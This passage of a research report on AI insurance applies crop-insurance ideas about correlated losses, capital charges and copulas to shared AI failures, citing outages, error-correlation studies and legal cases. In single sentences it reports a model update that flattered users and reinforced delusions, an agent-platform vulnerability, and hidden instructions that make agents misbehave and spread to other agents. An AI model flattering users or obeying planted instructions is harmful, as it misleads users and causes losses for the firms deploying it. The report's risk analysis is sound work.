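| Expected claims | $20 million | $20 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Standard deviation | $1.4 million | $49 million | $4.4 million | $490 million |
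| Cost of 1-in-200 year | $23.7 million | $507.5 million | $211.5 million | $5.1 billion |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $2,030 | $5,900 | $2,009 | $5,900 |

If the insurer grows tenfold and losses are independent, the standard deviation falls from 7 percent of expected claims to about 2 percent, and the small charge for capital shrinks too. With the shared cause, the standard deviation stays at 245 percent of expected claims, so the larger insurer needs ten times as much capital.

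The $5,900 premium depends on the assumed return on capital and on the assumption that the insurer sells nothing else. Using the 15 percent pre-tax return in Busse and colleagues would raise it to about $9,300. But if the insurer already holds a few hundred million dollars against hurricanes, the same money can back both risks, as in Smith's argument about reinsuring drought. The insurer could then charge these policyholders for much less than $487.5 million of capital, which would lower the premium.

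Busse and colleagues found the same effect with a milder shared cause. In their model, each policy has six chances of a loss, each with a probability of one in six. A rare crisis raises that probability to one in two, which triples expected losses. With 10,000 policies and no possibility of a crisis, the capital charge is about 0.3 percent of expected losses. A 1 percent chance of a crisis raises it to 28 percent.

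### Losses that move together mainly in bad years

The correlation of 0.12 was enough to calculate the standard deviation, but not the cost of the 1-in-200 year. If the shared cause struck one year in ten instead of one in a hundred, and hit about one policyholder in six instead of half, a suitably lower rate of ordinary claims would keep expected claims at $20 million, the correlation at 0.12 and the standard deviation at $49 million. But the 1-in-200 year would cost about $170 million instead of $507.5 million, and the premium would fall from $59 million to about $32 million.

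A common shortcut is to assume that total claims follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, on which the 1-in-200 year lies 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. That would put claims in such a year at $146 million for either pool. An insurer that held only this amount for the pool with the rarer and larger event would run out of money after paying less than a third of that year's claims.

Feng and Hayes warn that crop yields are also much more strongly correlated in extreme weather than in normal years. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) describes a similar pattern in Florida. Flood and wind damage are often unrelated, since a river can rise without a storm and a storm can pass without much rain, but a severe hurricane causes both. In monthly claims by county from 2002 to 2006, the highest flood claims tended to coincide with the highest wind claims.

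Statisticians can describe such patterns with a copula, a function that links the rankings of two quantities. It can show, for example, how likely a county's worst month for wind is to also be its worst for floods. The best-known kind, the Gaussian copula, takes its pattern from the normal curve. Unless two losses are perfectly correlated, the link it implies between them weakens as they become more extreme and disappears in the limit.

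Goodwin and Hungerford (2015), in *Copula-Based Models of Systemic Risk in U.S. Agriculture*, examined how the federal crop program prices revenue policies, which pay when a low price, a low yield or both reduce a farmer's income. These policies made up nearly 70 percent of the program's liability in 2013, and the program's rate-setting method for them amounts to using a Gaussian copula. Goodwin and Hungerford tried several alternatives, including combinations of different copulas for different pairs of risks. The combinations generally fitted the data better, and the choice of copula could change premium rates significantly. However, a better fit is only limited evidence that a model estimates disaster losses well, because most of the data come from ordinary years.

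The shared cause may also be missing from the records. An event with a 1 percent yearly chance has about a 74 percent chance of not happening in 30 years. If it didn't happen during the 30 years of claims an underwriter has from the example pool, the underwriter would see only independent losses, at a rate of 1.5 percent, and would charge about $15 million for cover that should cost $59 million.

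Comparing policyholders in pairs may not reveal shared causes of loss. Kousky and Cooke compared flood insurance claims in randomly chosen pairs of US counties. The average correlation was 0.04, and 91 percent of the correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. When they compared total claims from 500 random counties with the total from 500 others, the average correlation was 0.71. The weak correlations between individual counties had added up, as the pair terms do in the variance formula. An underwriter looking for shared causes in claims data should therefore compare large groups of policyholders.

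### How high capital costs can close a market

Even a small correlation between losses can raise premiums to two or three times the expected loss, which may drive buyers away. Kousky and Cooke calculated what an insurer must charge to be able to pay in 199 years out of 200 if it covers 10,000 homeowners, each with a 1 percent chance of losing the house. The premium is 1.26 times the expected loss if losses are independent, 1.85 times if their correlation is 0.001, and 3.58 times if it is 0.01.

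These multiples are high partly because the calculation requires each year's premiums to cover a bad year without drawing on shareholders' capital. But Kousky and Cooke use the normal curve, which can understate the cost of bad years.

They then asked which homeowners would gain from buying insurance, assuming a standard degree of risk aversion. When the premium is 1.26 times the expected loss, insurance makes sense for people whose house is between 37.5 and 98.8 percent of their wealth. Richer people do better bearing the risk themselves, and poorer people cannot afford the premium. At 1.85 times, the range narrows to between 75.5 and 98.2 percent, and at 3.58 times, no homeowner gains from buying. By the same rule, the example premium of $5,900, which is 2.95 times the expected loss, would suit only someone with about 94 percent of their wealth at stake. Businesses may decide differently,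 but a large company facing a $100,000 loss has even less reason to pay that much.

Duncan and Myers let farmers buy partial cover, whereas Kousky and Cooke's homeowners have to insure fully or not at all. In Duncan and Myers's model, a market can close even though every farmer would like some insurance at a fair price. Farmers dislike variation in their income, and buy less cover as the price rises. Insurers value expected profit minus a penalty for its variance, which works much like a charge for capital. Each insurer will sell crop insurance only if the result is at least as good as the best alternative use of its money.

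With independent losses, an insurer can always reach that level by signing up more farmers, because its profit grows in proportion to its risk. With correlated losses, its risk grows faster than its profit, so it offers each farmer less cover as it takes on more of them. Its total business levels off, and so does the benefit it gets from the business. Duncan and Myers show that the benefit can never exceed:

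(λs² − c)² / (2ψrs²)

As before, s² is the variance of one farmer's loss and r is the correlation. λ is the farmers' dislike of risk, ψ is the insurers', and c is the cost of providing cover. Because r is in the denominator, doubling the correlation halves the maximum. If the maximum is below what insurers can get elsewhere, no insurer sells at any price. Charging more doesn't help, because the formula already includes the drop in cover that farmers buy as the price rises.

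*The Economic Effects of Alternative Institutional Designs for U.S. Crop Insurance* (Duncan 1994) works through numerical cases with an earlier version of the model. In one case, each farmer has a 30 percent chance of losing half the crop. If losses are independent, farmers insure 35 percent of the loss. They insure 18 percent at a correlation of 0.1 and 6 percent at 0.2, and at 0.3 there is no market. If the benefit that insurers require is doubled, there is no market at a correlation of 0.14.

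Duncan chose these numbers only for illustration, so they do not show how much correlation would close a real market. The results also depend heavily on how risk-averse insurers are. When Duncan made insurers a tenth as averse to risk, farmers insured 27 percent of the loss even with perfectly correlated losses. Duncan and Myers defend their assumption of cautious insurers by pointing out that crop insurance companies tended to be small, privately owned and poorly diversified. A large insurer with many lines of business would probably be closer to Duncan's less risk-averse case.

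In this model, an insurer that passes half its premiums and half its losses to a reinsurer has a smaller version of the same business, and the maximum benefit does not change. This kind of reinsurance can make cover cheaper in an existing market, but it cannot create a market where correlated losses have prevented one. Subsidised reinsurance can, because the reinsurer takes on a larger share of the losses than of the premiums. The model leaves out the large, diversified private reinsurers that Smith has in mind.

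### What an underwriter has to estimate

To price the risk of one event affecting many policyholders, an underwriter needs to estimate the yearly chance of the event, the share of policyholders it would hit, and the loss to each of them. The table varies these estimates one at a time in the example and holds ordinary claims constant.

| Change to the example | Expected claims | Cost of 1-in-200 year | Premium before expenses |
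|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 percent chance, half the policies, $100,000 each) | $20.0 million | $507.5 million | $59.0 million |
| Chance doubles to 2 percent | $24.9 million | $508 million | $63.6 million |
| Share doubles to all policies | $24.9 million | $1,000 million | $102.9 million |
| Loss from the event doubles to $200,000 | $25.0 million | $1,007.5 million | $103.6 million |
| Chance falls to 0.6 percent | $18.0 million | $507 million | $57.1 million |
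| Chance falls to 0.4 percent | $17.0 million | $19 million | $17.2 million |

Doubling either the share or the loss raises the premium by about three-quarters, because it doubles the cost of the bad year. Doubling the chance of a bad year raises the premium by only 8 percent, because the insurer already had to hold enough capital to cover one.

The last two rows are an exception. When the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, the premium drops by 70 percent, because the event is now rarer than once in 200 years and the capital standard no longer requires the insurer to hold capital for it. Nobody can tell a chance of 0.6 percent from one of 0.4 percent for an event that has never happened, so an underwriter who wants to offer a low price can easily justify the lower estimate.

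Insurers can avoid this sudden drop by holding capital for the average cost of the worst 0.5 percent of years instead of the ordinary measure, which is the lowest cost in that group. With a 0.4 percent chance of the event, that average is about $410 million and the premium is about $48 million. Busse and colleagues recommend caution for the same reason. With a 1-in-1,000 crisis and a 1-in-100 capital standard, the ordinary measure barely changed, while using the average of the worst years raised the capital charge almost ninefold.

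The loss to each policyholder is often the easiest of the three to bound, because the policy has a limit. Losses can still vary widely below that limit. Kousky and Cooke found that US flood claims, even after adjusting for local income, included values so extreme that combining random groups of 50 counties hardly made the totals more predictable, while crop losses became noticeably steadier in groups of only ten.

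The share of policyholders affected is often harder to estimate because it depends on what they have in common, such as a supplier or a piece of software, and the insurer may never have asked about that.

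## Finding the causes that could hit many AI users at once

Underwriters can find shared causes of farm losses on a weather map, but to find shared causes of AI losses they have to ask each insured company what it depends on. As far as public reports show, no AI failure had caused a large insured loss across many policyholders by early December 2026, so the evidence comes from tests of AI models and from failures of ordinary software.

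### How a shared cause turns into claims

The simplest candidate is an outage. Suppose a popular AI model goes offline, and hundreds of online shops that use it to take orders lose sales. Shops whose cyber insurance covers failures at suppliers can claim for the lost income, but only if the outage outlasts a waiting period, typically four to twelve hours (CFO Brew, 2024). A three-hour outage may therefore produce no claims, while a two-day outage could produce one from nearly every covered shop.

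Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that most developers of AI applications keep a second provider ready to take over. That helps less if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60 percent of the cloud services used by AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf).

A faulty update is harder to notice because the model keeps running. In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A similar update might make customer-service chatbots at many companies promise refunds too readily, and customers would then demand the money.

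The total might still be small. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statement, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. If 10,000 companies each had one such customer, they would owe about 8 million Canadian dollars in total, but if each had a hundred, they would owe 812 million.

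Attackers can also exploit one flaw in many places. Researchers found that every agent built with Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce, had a vulnerability that could expose customer data. If criminals had found it first, many of Salesforce's customers could have claimed on their cyber policies for the cost of investigating the breach and answering lawsuits. Trout and colleagues also describe hidden instructions that make an AI agent misbehave and pass the instructions on to other agents. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote.

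A court ruling can produce claims without any technical failure. For example, an appeals court might rule that employers discriminate unlawfully when they rank job applicants with a certain kind of AI tool. Every employer in that court's jurisdiction that had used such a tool could then face lawsuits, perhaps from applicants it rejected years earlier. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped cause the US market for business liability insurance to nearly collapse in the 1980s.

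AI can also cause losses at companies that do not use it. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years.

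If criminals made the same discovery before most companies had switched, they might read private data or impersonate trusted websites. The victims would claim on their cyber policies, whether or not they had used an AI model, so an insurer that counted only customers who use AI would miss most of this exposure. Insurers have some time to ask policyholders when they plan to switch, whereas a crop insurer has no comparable time to prepare once a drought has begun.

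A hypothetical insurer has sold policies with a $2 million limit to 1,000 companies. Of these companies, 350 use the same model provider, and 150 of those have a tested backup with another provider. The table shows the most the insurer could owe for each cause if the policies cover it.

| Shared cause | Companies exposed | Most the insurer could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Long outage at the provider | 200 without a backup | $400 million |
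| Faulty update by the provider | 350 | $700 million |
| Attack on a tool for building agents | 300 that use the tool | $600 million |
| Court ruling on AI hiring tools | 120 that use them where the ruling applies | $240 million |
| Break in widely used cryptography | 1,000 | $2 billion |

The faulty update exposes more companies than the outage because a backup usually takes over when a model stops responding but not when it gives wrong answers. Few companies would lose the full $2 million, so these figures are upper limits. Many insurers could not fill in the middle column because, as Trout and colleagues point out, nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies or tools.

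### The argument that one provider's mistake defeats pooling

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted earlier on correlated AI risk, thinks the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS quotes him on what the industry could not afford, which is an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

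The two cases can cost the same, since 10,000 losses of $50,000 also total $500 million. But an insurer with one policy can owe no more than that policy's limit, while after a provider's mistake it may not know how many of its policies will pay. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per company. A thousand claims at a $25 million limit would cost $25 billion, compared with the nearly $15 billion in premiums that cyber insurers worldwide collected in 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). A thousand losses that large is an extreme assumption, but the insurer has no claims history to support a better one.

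A few companies supply most AI models, so a single failure could plausibly affect many users at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of deployments. If the three had equal shares, a failure at one could reach about 27 percent of users. In the earlier pricing example, the event hit half of policyholders and the premium was about $59 million. If it hit 27 percent instead, the premium would be about $39 million, still nearly twice the $20.3 million for independent losses.

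Leung and colleagues go further and argue that a premium high enough for the worst case would be more than buyers would plausibly pay. They reason from the insurability criteria, without estimating how often a provider fails or how much its customers lose. Their conclusion does not follow if most failures last hours and cost each customer little.

### Whether different models make the same errors

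An insurer might limit its exposure by covering customers of many AI providers, much as a crop insurer might sell policies in several states. This works only if the providers' models fail on different things. Four recent studies tested whether they do, though none measured financial losses to companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to count how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are now old, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers and counted the problems that every model got wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier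 Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) had seven models trade in 64 invented market situations, then compared the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain.

| Study | Shared errors found | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer in 60% of cases where both were wrong | 33% if models chose wrong answers at random |
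| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong answer in 42% of such cases | 13% if models chose wrong answers at random |
| Spiro | Average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors | 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |
| Chen | Every model wrong on 5.2% of problems | 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs |
| Ross and colleagues | Averaging many models removed only about half the variance of one model | Nearly all of it if models were independent |

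Ross and colleagues' result follows from the same variance formula as an insurer's claims, with models in place of policies. Chen made the prediction with a Gaussian copula, which again understated how often all the models fail together. But Chen's estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Some of the correlation Spiro found is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

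Spreading policies across providers seems to help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, by about two percentage points in one set of questions and seven in the other. Ross and colleagues found no significant difference, but they tested only seven models and could easily have missed a small one. Both studies found that more capable models had more errors in common. Better models also make fewer errors, so an insurer might receive fewer ordinary claims but find them more closely linked.

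Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 companies that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest. If the companies had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen model to rank them, about 20 percent received none. This does not prove discrimination, since a weak applicant might deserve 20 rejections. But if a court found the rankings unlawful, many applicants could each sue many employers.

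Different models may also share weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of a few leading ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the smaller models can inherit the leading models' flaws. An insurer's records might then list five separate products that are all vulnerable to the same attack.

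How companies use AI also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied programmers in coding contests and found that AI assistants seemed to make their code more alike in style and detail but left their overall approaches varied. It suggests that the approaches could converge too if people left more decisions to the model.

Even errors that every model shares don't necessarily cause losses all at once. If every model misreads the same kind of contract clause, companies will make that mistake at a fairly steady rate, and an insurer can use past claims to set premiums. These losses would be more like those from hail than from drought. A bad year requires something to change for many users at once, such as an update, a published method of attack or a court ruling. If models share the error involved, the losses are larger because customers of other providers are affected too.

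The change can also come from outside the models. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders normally moved prices closer to the true value. But in markets with only AI traders, when the researchers gave every trader commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, prices missed the true value by five to seven times the usual amount. All the traders in each simulation used the same model, so the result may overstate what would happen in a market where traders use different models.

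### What earlier shared failures cost insurers

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. CrowdStrike closely resembles an AI model provider because nearly 60 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were its customers. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and that cyber insurance would cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of that.

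Estimates of the insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage overlap. Parametrix estimated $540 million to $1.08 billion for the Fortune 500 alone. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion (Gorelick, 2024, *CrowdStrike outage will cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in damages*). CyberCube, which models cyber losses, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion worldwide, or about 3 to 10 percent of a year's cyber premiums. Its model suggests a loss of that size every two to six years.

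Private insurers easily absorbed the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The large cyber insurer Beazley did not change its financial guidance, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). A year later, insurance industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effects had been negligible, though they also described the outage as a "close call". By comparison, federal crop insurance claims from the 2012 drought were about 157 percent of premiums.

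Insurers paid little partly because customers bore most of the loss. Many large companies had agreed to high retentions and low limits, and many others recovered before their waiting periods ended. Guy Carpenter also found that the outage affected fewer than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance.

If an outage affected 20 percent of insured companies and cost insurers as much per company as CrowdStrike's did, insurers would lose at least $6 billion to $20 billion, based on Guy Carpenter's estimate, against premiums of about $15 billion. This probably overstates the danger, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large companies with unusually large losses. Still, a failure at one of the three main model providers could plausibly affect that share of insured companies as more companies adopt AI.

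The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 began in Ukraine and spread to dozens of countries. Some estimates put the damage above $4 billion, according to Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike*. The insured share is harder to estimate than CrowdStrike's, because companies also claimed under policies that were not written with cyberattacks in mind. Insurers stayed in business, but Leung and colleagues recount that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required property reinsurance contracts either to cover cyber losses explicitly or to exclude them. This kept insurers from covering such losses by accident again.

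Smaller shared failures have become fairly common. In 2025 a ransomware attack disrupted MUSE, software that airlines use to check in passengers. William Altman of CyberCube told S&P Global (2025) that such an event produces "many small-to-mid claims" for dozens of insurers. Cloud outages also seem to have been manageable. CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage might be the largest loss from a single event in about 20 years of specialized cyber insurance. If so, every earlier cloud outage in that period cost those insurers less.

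Failures that come close together can also have separate causes. According to S&P Global, attackers disrupted Change Healthcare, which processes health payments, and CDK Global, which makes software for car dealerships, in 2024, while CrowdStrike's outage that year was not malicious. An insurer that treated the three as one event would overestimate how large a single shared failure can be.

AI could also contribute indirectly to a shared failure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Trout and colleagues. Software makers have to fix such flaws, and a rushed fix can itself be faulty. If many companies installed the same faulty fix at the same time, the result could resemble the CrowdStrike outage.

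Some large losses from AI have fallen on a single company. According to CSIS, Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, so the cost did not fall on thousands of policyholders or their insurers. Leung and colleagues say their warning about provider concentration would be wrong if a serious provider failure caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage comes close to such a case, but it was not an AI failure, and insurers had covered only a small part of the loss.

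### How the AI causes differ from drought

A crop insurer can limit how many policies it sells in one county, but a faulty AI model could affect a dentist in Ohio and a bank in Madrid on the same day. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar point from the reinsurance broker, that natural catastrophes have clearer limits in place and time. One failure could also lead to claims under several kinds of insurance, such as cyber and professional liability, which would add to an insurer's total losses even if separate departments manage those policies.

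AI insurers also have no natural closing date for sales, such as planting time, so companies might rush to buy cover after hearing of a defect, much as farmers did in 1917.

**Reversible updates.** A bad update, unlike a drought, can be reversed. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in a week, and CrowdStrike supplied a fix quickly enough for many customers to avoid a claim. Trout and colleagues add that developers replace much of the technology every few months, so hidden defects have less time to build up losses. Quick fixes and frequent replacement lower accumulation from outages and bad updates, although they do not undo refunds already promised or job rejections already sent. Neither helps with a court ruling, and every company that uses weak cryptography has to work to replace it.

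**Claims spread over years.** A farmer knows by harvest whether the crop has failed, while an applicant rejected by an AI tool may sue years later. The delay spreads payments out, which helps an insurer that would struggle to pay them all at once. But it can also raise the total, because the insurer may sell several more years of policies before it learns that the tool was unlawful, and it can still owe money on expired policies that cover harm done during their term.

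One company may let a model send refunds automatically, while another has an employee read every message first. The same bad update would lose the first company money but mostly take up employees' time at the second. Providers also offer several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, according to Trout and colleagues. This variety lowers accumulation, but by less if the models share errors or if companies stop checking the models' work.

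**Contracts that leave losses with users.** OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other model providers offer comparable terms. A company that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million could recover at most $50,000. After its outage, CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about 1 percent of the estimated Fortune 500 loss.

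Such terms raise accumulation for insurers that cover the users, because after a failure thousands of users claim on their own policies, and their insurers can recover little from the company that caused it. Without the terms, much of the loss might fall on the provider and its insurers, and the limits of the provider's policies would cap what those insurers pay. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. Copyright is an exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against certain intellectual property claims, which moves those losses back to the providers.

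## Checking whether AI losses can be priced and verified

An AI loss can be unconnected to any other loss and still be uninsurable. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI model to draft tax advice, the model misstates a rule, and one client overpays by $40,000. If no other firm makes the same mistake, the loss resembles hail damage on a single farm. But the insurer can't set a premium without some idea of how often such mistakes happen, and when a claim arrives it has to establish what went wrong and how much it owes.

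### How a hail claim differs from an AI claim

After a hailstorm, an adjuster visits the field, counts the destroyed plants in a sample of rows and calculates the share of the crop lost. Nobody has to be at fault, and the claim cannot exceed the amount insured on each acre. The industry has national hail results going back to 1948, and hail damages corn much as it did then.

In the accounting case, the insurer and the firm may disagree about the cause. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, describe this problem in professional liability insurance, which pays when a professional's mistake harms a client. An underwriter may be willing to cover an accountant who fails to notice a model's error, but not a fault in the firm's software, which would generally fall under a technology or cyber policy. The firm could attribute the same wrong figure to the accountant's oversight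 or to the software.

Fault is also uncertain. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many legal scholars expect it to be infeasible in most cases to prove that an AI company was negligent or its product defective, because nobody can see how the model reached its decision. This difficulty could reduce what insurers pay out, but under mainstream legal theory it is a reason to make companies that sell AI liable without proof of fault. An insurer setting a premium today does not know which rule a court will apply later.

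Even when everyone agrees on cause and fault, the insurer's payment may depend on whether the losses count as one claim or several. Suppose the accounting firm's policy has a $1 million limit and a $25,000 retention for each claim, with no overall limit for the year, and the model gives ten clients the same bad advice, costing each $400,000. The insurer pays $1 million if this is one claim and $3.75 million if it is ten. If 100 clients lost $20,000 each, the insurer would again pay $1 million for one claim but nothing for 100 claims, because each loss falls below the retention. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect such disputes when an AI tool repeats an error.

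Past claims are also a weaker guide for AI than for hail, because last year's errors may have come from a model the client no longer uses.

### The Geneva Association's assessment

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) assessed generative AI, which produces text, images or code, against Berliner's nine criteria. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, published the report. Eling also co-wrote the microinsurance review that sorted the criteria into three groups.

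| Criterion | Assessment of generative AI | Singled out as a main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Hard to judge without systematic testing of the models | No |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty AI-written code, or a failure in health care or finance, could exceed what insurers can pay | Yes |
| Average loss per event | Fines and the effects of misinformation could make typical losses high | Yes |
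| Loss frequency | Too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term | No |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check the risks and how clients manage them | Yes |
| Insurance premium | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond what small companies can afford | No |
| Cover limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may conflict with society's values | No |
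| Legal restrictions | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing | No |

Jia and colleagues name average loss as a main problem, but CSIS's account of this assessment names loss frequency instead. Of the three main problems, only maximum possible loss is closely related to correlation between losses. An underwriter who checked AI harms only for shared causes would miss the other two.

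Jia and colleagues rate older kinds of AI, which predict or classify, as considerably easier to insure. Such a system does one narrow task, so an insurer can measure how often it is wrong. Users can ask a general chatbot almost anything. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to their report, says this makes it extremely difficult to anticipate every possible incident. Asaka adds that outsiders can learn less about a company's AI than about its cybersecurity, because most of the AI runs inside the company.

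Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They had few claims to work from, and they rated generative AI as a whole, although a customer-service chatbot and a diagnostic system pose very different risks. The rating for average loss seems the weakest for this reason, since a typical chatbot error may cost very little.

The report also includes a February 2025 survey of demand, in which the Geneva Association polled 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies already using generative AI, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90 percent wanted cover for the technology's risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine, explains that the increase applies to a company's whole insurance bill. At that rate, a company that spends $200,000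 a year on insurance would pay at least $20,000 more for AI cover.

AI cover may therefore be easier to sell than crop cover, since some studies found that farmers would refuse a premium only 5 percent above their expected loss. But the figures for farmers and companies measure different things, and the surveyed companies were not looking at an actual policy with a stated limit and exclusions. More than 60 percent of medium and large companies also believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI, which gives them little reason to buy more. Fewer than 40 percent of the smallest companies would pay 10 percent extra.

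### Losses from 600 dollars to 1.5 billion

Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars, about 600 US dollars, over its chatbot's false statement. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, about 2.5 million times as much. A tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government complaint that its hiring software discriminated against applicants, a case that Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives as an example of AI liability.

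Suppose an insurer treated all of these as one kind of loss, and that one claim in 10,000 cost $1.5 billion while the rest cost $600 each. The average claim would be about $150,600, and more than 99 percent of the money would go to the single large claim. An insurer with no such claim in its records would estimate the average at $600. If large claims were one in 20,000 instead, the average would be about half as much, $75,600. The right premium therefore depends almost entirely on the frequency of an event the insurer may never have seen.

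These losses belong in different classes. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to one customer. Anthropic's settlement was over the company's decision to copy books, not a model's mistake. Munich Re puts copyright damages at up to $30,000 per infringement, so a developer that infringed 50,000 works could owe $1.5 billion even if no customer was harmed. In the hiring case, the cost depends on how many applicants the software rejected and on what the law counts as discrimination.

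Chatbot errors are much easier to price when they are separated from copyright suits against model developers. An insurer could collect data on a few thousand chatbot errors and calculate a fairly reliable average loss. It could not do that for the copyright suits, because there are only a few large developers and each has its own legal history.

Sorting by type of harm still leaves a wide range of losses within each type, partly because an AI system can repeat a mistake so quickly. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) compares a faulty diagnostic system with a doctor who makes the same error. It cites a study of CT scans in which the AI took 0.744 minutes per diagnosis and doctors took 3.623. At those speeds, 100 copies of the system could misdiagnose about 487 patients in the time a doctor needs to misdiagnose one. A single hospital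 group could therefore have a very large claim even if no other policyholder had any.

### What insurers cannot see about their clients

Many insurers do not know which of their clients use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that run underwriting at Lloyd's, collected 144 responses to a survey on AI losses, 94 percent of them from underwriters (*LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, 2026). The association explains that many respondents found the questions hard to answer because it is "not always clear" whether a client uses AI in its ordinary business, underwriters collect little data on the subject, and claims records seldom show whether AI contributed to a loss.

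The underwriters were nevertheless fairly confident in their clients' precautions. Of those asked about AI that gives bad professional advice, 89 percent thought the existing precautions were adequate. This is weak evidence that the precautions work, because the underwriters were giving opinions and at most 19 people answered about any of the four scenarios the association analyzed. But it does suggest that some underwriters would offer cover without checking much.

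In September 2026 the consulting firm BCG was still warning that insurers risk "silent coverage" of AI losses, under policies that do not mention AI, because they cannot see their exposure (Intelligent Insurer, *Insurers risk 'silent AI' without exposure visibility*, 2026). The same month, the company KYND launched a tool that detects AI on companies' websites (Beinsure, *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting*, 2026). Such a tool could find a customer-service chatbot but would probably miss an AI model that accountants use internally.

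**Adverse selection.** Suppose an insurer covers companies against wrong promises by their chatbots. At half of the companies, employees check any promise of a refund, and the expected loss is $1,000 a year per company. At the other half, nobody checks, and the expected loss is $5,000. If the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to charge every company $3,000 plus expenses. Careful companies would be paying more than three times their expected loss, and if they dropped out, the insurer would have to charge the rest $5,000 plus expenses.

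The Geneva Association's survey gives some sign of this. Demand for cover was higher among companies that used generative AI heavily and among those that had already had a severe failure. But an insurer can ask about both and charge more, much as car insurers charge more to people who drive a lot or have had accidents. Jia and colleagues also measured demand partly by whether a company thought it was already covered, which is a poor guide to whether it wants to buy. The more serious risk may be that clients know things the insurer never asks about, such as complaints that have not yet become lawsuits, just as farmers in 1917 bought cover when they could already see their wheat failing.

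**Moral hazard.** Ge and Zhu model an AI company that can reduce its errors by spending money, for example on more training data, while its insurer sees only the losses that follow. Suppose spending $300,000 would cut the company's expected losses from $1 million to $500,000. An uninsured company would spend the money and come out $200,000 ahead. If the insurer pays half of every loss, the company would save only $250,000 by spending $300,000, so it would not spend the money. In this example, the company would still spend it if the insurer paid less than 40 percent of each loss.

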